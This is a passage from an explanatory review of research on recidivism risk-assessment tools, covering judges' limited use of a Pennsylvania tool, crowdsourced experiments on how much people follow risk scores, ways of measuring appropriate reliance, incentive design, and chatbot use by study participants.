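*Ghosting the Machine* draws on interviews with 15 judges in five counties, out of 86 approached. Those who agreed were probably more interested in such tools than most judges, yet only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report. The commission's figures also show no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

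Many judges hardly knew the tool existed. Several asked the interviewer to show them where it was on the form, and one phoned a supervising judge because they didn't believe their county used it. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted its information campaign.

Judges who knew about the tool had practical reasons to ignore it. They had settled habits about ordering reports, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. A report could also take 60 days or more, and waiting for it might keep a low-risk person in jail longer than the eventual sentence would have. One judge refused to hold someone for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

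About half the judges worried that a tool overlooks a defendant's humanity, and some feared racial bias. But these concerns were usually secondary, and most judges wanted more data when sentencing. Over half would have preferred different information, such as how various sentences affect reoffending or how the tool reached its result.

Other studies have found more deliberate resistance. *Ghosting the Machine* cites research on police and courts that found staff dragging their feet or corrupting the data when they feared that algorithms would be used to monitor them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* reports that in studies of pretrial hearings, court staff and officials had mixed opinions of risk scores, and some used them more than others.

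Only one of the four Pennsylvania judges who strongly supported risk assessment regularly consulted this tool. Others preferred the more detailed assessment that their county's probation department already supplied. In crowdsourced experiments, by contrast, people who said they distrusted a score often shifted their judgments toward it anyway.

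## Which design choices account for the different results

In one experiment by Green and Chen, seeing a risk score closed 59% of the gap between participants' predictions and the tool's. In the Pennsylvania experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, it closed 9%. The two teams used different defendants, asked for different kinds of answers and paid people by different rules, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

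### The main experiments side by side

In the last three columns, percentages are the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, Green and Chen's figures are average rewards (1 minus the Brier score), and the Catalan figures are AUCs, so figures can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| Experiment | Base rate | Facts shown | Answer | Advice | Feedback | Pay | People alone | People with tool | Tool alone |
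|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressel and Farid | 48% | 7 | Yes or no | None | Every case | $1, plus $5 for over 65% right | 62.1% | – | 65.2% |
| Lin and colleagues, any arrest | 48% | Short vignette | Probability | None | Some participants | $1, plus up to $5 by Brier score | 62% (64% with feedback) | – | 65% |
| Lin and colleagues, violent arrest | 11% | Short vignette | Probability | None | Some participants | Same | 60% (83% with feedback) | – | 89% |
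| Green and Chen, 2018 | 30% | The tool's 5, plus race and sex | Probability | Percentage, at once | None | $2, plus up to $2 by Brier score | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Green and Chen, 2019 | About 30% | The tool's 5, plus race and sex | Probability | Percentage, at once or after a first answer | One condition | Bonus by Brier score | 0.750 | 0.774 at once, 0.782 after a first answer, 0.751 with feedback | 0.803 |
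| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | 48% | 7 | Yes or no | Yes or no, after a first answer | None | Flat £2 | 60.2% | 61.6% | 68% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 42% | Most of the tool's | Both | Percentage, at once or after a first answer | First 14 cases | $1.50, plus up to $5 for both kinds of answer | 56.7% | 57.6% | 66.3% |
| Portela and colleagues, crowd workers | 27% | 23 | Risk estimate | Category and percentage, after a first answer | 3 practice cases | £7.50 an hour, plus £1 for an AUC above 0.7 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

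The studies can be roughly compared by the share of the gap that the score closed, which was 45% to 60% in Green and Chen's experiments (excluding the condition with feedback), about half in Catalonia, 18% for Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, and 9% in Pennsylvania.

The two lowest figures come from yes-or-no accuracy. The Pennsylvania participants also gave percentages, and measured by the AUC of those percentages, they closed 28% of the gap on the same cases. So part of the spread comes from how researchers score the answers. It is unclear how much of the remaining spread also comes from scoring, because AUC and the Brier score measure different things too.

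### Effects that researchers have isolated

The experiments described so far tested several design choices by randomly assigning participants to two versions of the same task. Any difference in results beyond chance must come from the difference between the versions.

| Design choice | Effect within a study |
|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | Large gain in yes-or-no accuracy when arrests were rare, little or none when they were common. It removed almost all of the score's benefit for probability estimates. |
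| Answering before seeing the score | Slightly better estimates for Green and Chen, no difference in accuracy for Fogliato and colleagues |
| Explaining the score | No significant gain in accuracy over the score alone |
| What the bonus rewards | Paying for agreement with the tool roughly doubled switching. Paying for accuracy didn't increase it. |
| Percentage or relative rank | Crowd workers' AUC rose by 0.08 with percentages and 0.02 with ranks |
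| Raising or lowering the displayed score | Participants' own ratings differed by 57% as much as the displayed scores did |
| Adding facts to the vignette | A statistical model ranked people better, but participants did not |

These effects don't always hold in other designs. The effect of feedback, for example, depends on how common the outcome is and how researchers score the answers.

Whether people make an estimate before seeing the score also affects what they say about the tool. In Pennsylvania, participants who made an estimate first reported changing 59% of their estimates because of the score, while those who saw the score immediately reported changing 36%. The first group's final estimates were only about three points closer to the tool's than the second group's. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that writing down a first estimate made people more aware of the tool's influence. A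 researcher who relied on self-reports could therefore overestimate how much the order affects reliance on the tool.

The evidence on two other design choices is weaker but still useful. Lin and colleagues varied the base rate, but without random assignment. Fogliato and colleagues asked every participant for both kinds of answer, so their study doesn't show what people would have done if asked for only one.

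### Comparisons that the evidence does not support

Other features vary only between studies, including the defendants, the tool's quality, what participants learned about its accuracy, the number of cases, whether the advice was a percentage or a yes-or-no answer, and how participants were screened. Attention checks removed most of the people who started the Pennsylvania survey, while Green and Chen excluded only 47 of the 601 who finished theirs. But Green and Chen had already turned away people who couldn't pass a comprehension test, so the exclusion rates aren't directly comparable.

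That rules out several conclusions that readers might draw from the table:

- *People follow a yes or no more readily than a percentage.* Participants switched to the tool's answer somewhat more often in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues than in Pennsylvania. Fogliato and colleagues think that the form of the advice explains why the two experiments differ, but the first also had flat pay, no feedback and a reminder of the tool's accuracy with every case.
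- *Laypeople predict better in Broward County than in Pennsylvania.* The base rates, vignettes and defendants all differed.
- *Lin and colleagues contradict Green and Chen on feedback.* They measured different things, so both results can be true.
- *Answering first prevents people from responding to scores differently by race.* The Pennsylvania experiment, which found no racial difference, also differed from the others in its tool and its use of feedback.

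A fairly cheap experiment could settle whether the format of the prediction accounts for the different results. It would randomly assign people to see either a percentage or a yes or no, and keep everything else the same.

### When copying the tool is the best policy

Most of these studies conclude that people underuse the risk score. The design makes that conclusion hard to avoid, because participants read the same facts the tool uses. If the tool makes the best possible estimate from those facts, any departure from it makes predictions less accurate on average, so participants do best by copying it every time.

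Participants in the Pennsylvania experiment read in their instructions that the tool used all the information they had and more. The extra information added little accuracy, since models restricted to the facts in the vignettes were right 65% to 66% of the time, about the same as the full tool. Participants were right 57% of the time, so missing information doesn't explain why they did worse than the tool.

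Green and Chen's participants likewise had little information that their tool lacked. Judges often have more, so some of their departures from a tool will be correct, and copying it may be worse than using their own judgement, as it generally was in the Wisconsin trial. An experiment in which participants have no extra information can't show whether people would use such information well. There is also no agreed way to score a release decision.

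Researchers also disagree about what good reliance means. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure it and found three competing views. A common definition is that people should accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. This definition fits recidivism poorly, because two defendants with identical records can have different outcomes. Someone who always copies a tool that is right 66% of the time would be counted as over-relying in 34 of every 100 cases, even if copying was the best available policy.

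Guo and colleagues argue that this definition produces contradictions. A group that does better than people alone but worse than the tool seems to rely on the tool too little. But it may also have lost most of its points by accepting wrong advice, which suggests that it relies on the tool too much.

### Separating two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the tool's answer. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each answer is right in similar cases, but not the outcome of this one, and gets the best attainable result by choosing accordingly.

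Suppose a hypothetical participant judges 100 defendants and disagrees with the tool about 40 of them. In the 60 cases where they agree, both are right 42 times. In 30 of the disagreements, the participant has no extra information, and the tool is right 24 times. In the other 10, the participant has heard something that isn't in the tool's data, and the participant is right 6 times.

| Policy | Correct out of 100 |
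|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 54 |
| Always follow the tool | 70 |
| Follow the tool in the 30 ordinary disagreements and keep the first answer in the other 10 | 72 |
| Follow the tool in only 20 disagreements, all of them ordinary | 66 |
| Follow the tool in 20 disagreements chosen at random | 62 |

The best attainable result is 72 correct answers. Suppose the participant follows the tool in 20 disagreements chosen at random, and so gets 62 right, ten fewer than the best. Six of those ten are lost because the participant follows the tool too rarely, since even the best choice of 20 disagreements would give only 66. Guo and colleagues call this *reliance loss*. The other four are lost because the participant follows the tool in the wrong cases, which they call *discrimination loss* (the term has nothing to do with race here).

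Telling people how accurate the tool is might reduce the first loss, but reducing the second requires helping them recognise cases where the tool is likely to be wrong.

The ideal decision-maker gets only two more cases right than someone who always follows the tool. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by this difference, which gives 3 and 2 in the example. If the participant had known nothing extra and the tool had been the better choice in every kind of disagreement, the difference would have been zero, and no participant could have beaten the tool except by luck.

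Lai and Tan ran an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Guo and colleagues found that the tool in it was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from the participants' answers. They concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to finding out whether people and a tool can do better together.

In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission test questions with a tool about as accurate as they were. People using the tool did better than either the people or the tool alone. Bansal and colleagues thought explanations hadn't helped because people relied on the tool too much, but Guo and colleagues traced most of the remaining loss to people following the tool on the wrong questions.

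The method assumes that people choose one answer or the other, but someone who thinks 60% and sees 40% may settle on 50%, which can be better than either. It also requires people to answer once before they see the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected this first answer and only four showed the advice immediately (some did both). Fewer studies therefore cover the situation of a judge who finds the score in the case file.

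### What an average can hide

Average influence has a similar weakness. An average of 0.4 could mean that everyone closes 40% of the gap between their own estimate and the tool's, or that people copy the tool in 40% of cases and ignore it in the rest.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI system for grammar, travel and picture questions. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI was right and estimated how accurate it would be in future. On average, they adjusted this estimate about half as much as they would have under a standard statistical rule. They left it unchanged 67% of the time, but when they did change it, the adjustment was close to the size given by the rule.

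These beliefs were about an AI system, not defendants, so people may revise recidivism estimates differently. Some people who gave the same number twice may also have changed their minds by too little to bother reporting. Studies that report average influence can easily also report how often people didn't change their estimates.

### The same pattern in other tasks

Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the experiment with altered COMPAS scores, later worked with Almaatouq and Malone on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which combines 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. Those experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they do not include the best-known recidivism experiments, from 2018 and 2019.

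They express each difference in standard deviations, so that results on different scales can be combined.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

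Recidivism prediction belongs in the last row. The tool usually predicts better than laypeople, and people who see its score usually predict better than those who don't, but worse than the tool. The recidivism results are therefore not peculiar to criminal justice.

One set of experiments in the review used the same interface for different tasks, each with a tool that was right 73% of the time. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the tool. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the tool. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the tool. Another possible explanation is that people notice details in a picture of a bird that the tool doesn't use, whereas a recidivism vignette contains little that the tool doesn't already use.

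The review found that neither explanations nor the type of participant had a significant effect. The finding about participants is mildly reassuring for researchers who use crowd workers in place of officials, but it has the same weakness as the table of recidivism experiments. Doctors and crowd workers usually did different tasks in different studies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and an average effect near zero may combine benefits in some with harms in others. Crowd workers and other novices were also the participants in 20 of the 22 studies in the narrower literature on good reliance.

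### How little was at stake

The Brier score rewards honest estimates only very gently. Green and Chen paid up to 8 cents for each of 25 answers in 2018. From the average rewards, the bonuses work out as follows:

| Strategy | Bonus for the whole session |
|---|---|
| Answer 50% every time | $1.50 |
| Average participant without the score | $1.51 |
| Average participant with the score | $1.57 |
| Copy the tool every time | $1.61 |

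The average participant who saw the score gave up 4 cents by not copying it. Some participants could easily have thought it worth 4 cents to make the task more interesting or to test their own judgement. So underuse in this experiment may partly reflect how little participants had to lose, rather than a failure to see that the tool was better. Yet larger rewards may not change much, since the 20p that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues put at stake on each answer had no detectable effect on switching in their small group.

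Dressel and Farid's $5 bonus had a different problem, because participants could lose it before the end. They needed 33 correct answers out of 50 and saw their accuracy as they went, so they would know the bonus was gone after an 18th mistake. Someone who was right 62% of the time would make that mistake around case 47, too late to matter much. Someone who was only guessing would make it around case 36 and then have no financial reason to keep trying.

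Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers in which crowd workers made decisions with AI, and found that researchers usually set the amount of pay without giving a reason. Of the 88 papers that described payment, 47 combined a base payment with a bonus, and most of the others used only a base payment. Kaur and colleagues propose a standard template for reporting payment and the reasons for it, which would at least let readers see when two experiments rewarded different behaviour.

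### Chatbots and new crowd experiments

New experiments also face a problem that hardly existed when most of these teams collected their data, because participants can now paste a vignette into a chatbot and submit its answer. If many people did this, the group working "alone" would include chatbot users without the researchers knowing, and the experiment would partly compare the risk score with a chatbot's predictions instead of people's own.

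Attention checks hidden in the vignette, like those in Pennsylvania, can catch people who don't read it, but a chatbot would easily pass them. Paying more for accuracy could give people a reason to use one. Timing each answer would help, because few people could copy a vignette into a chatbot and return its answer within ten seconds, though an automated script could.

Replacing the participants with a chatbot would avoid the recruitment problem, but the experiment would then measure the chatbot's predictions instead of people's. The Broward County file would be a particularly poor test of a chatbot because its outcomes have been public since 2016 and may be in the chatbot's training data.
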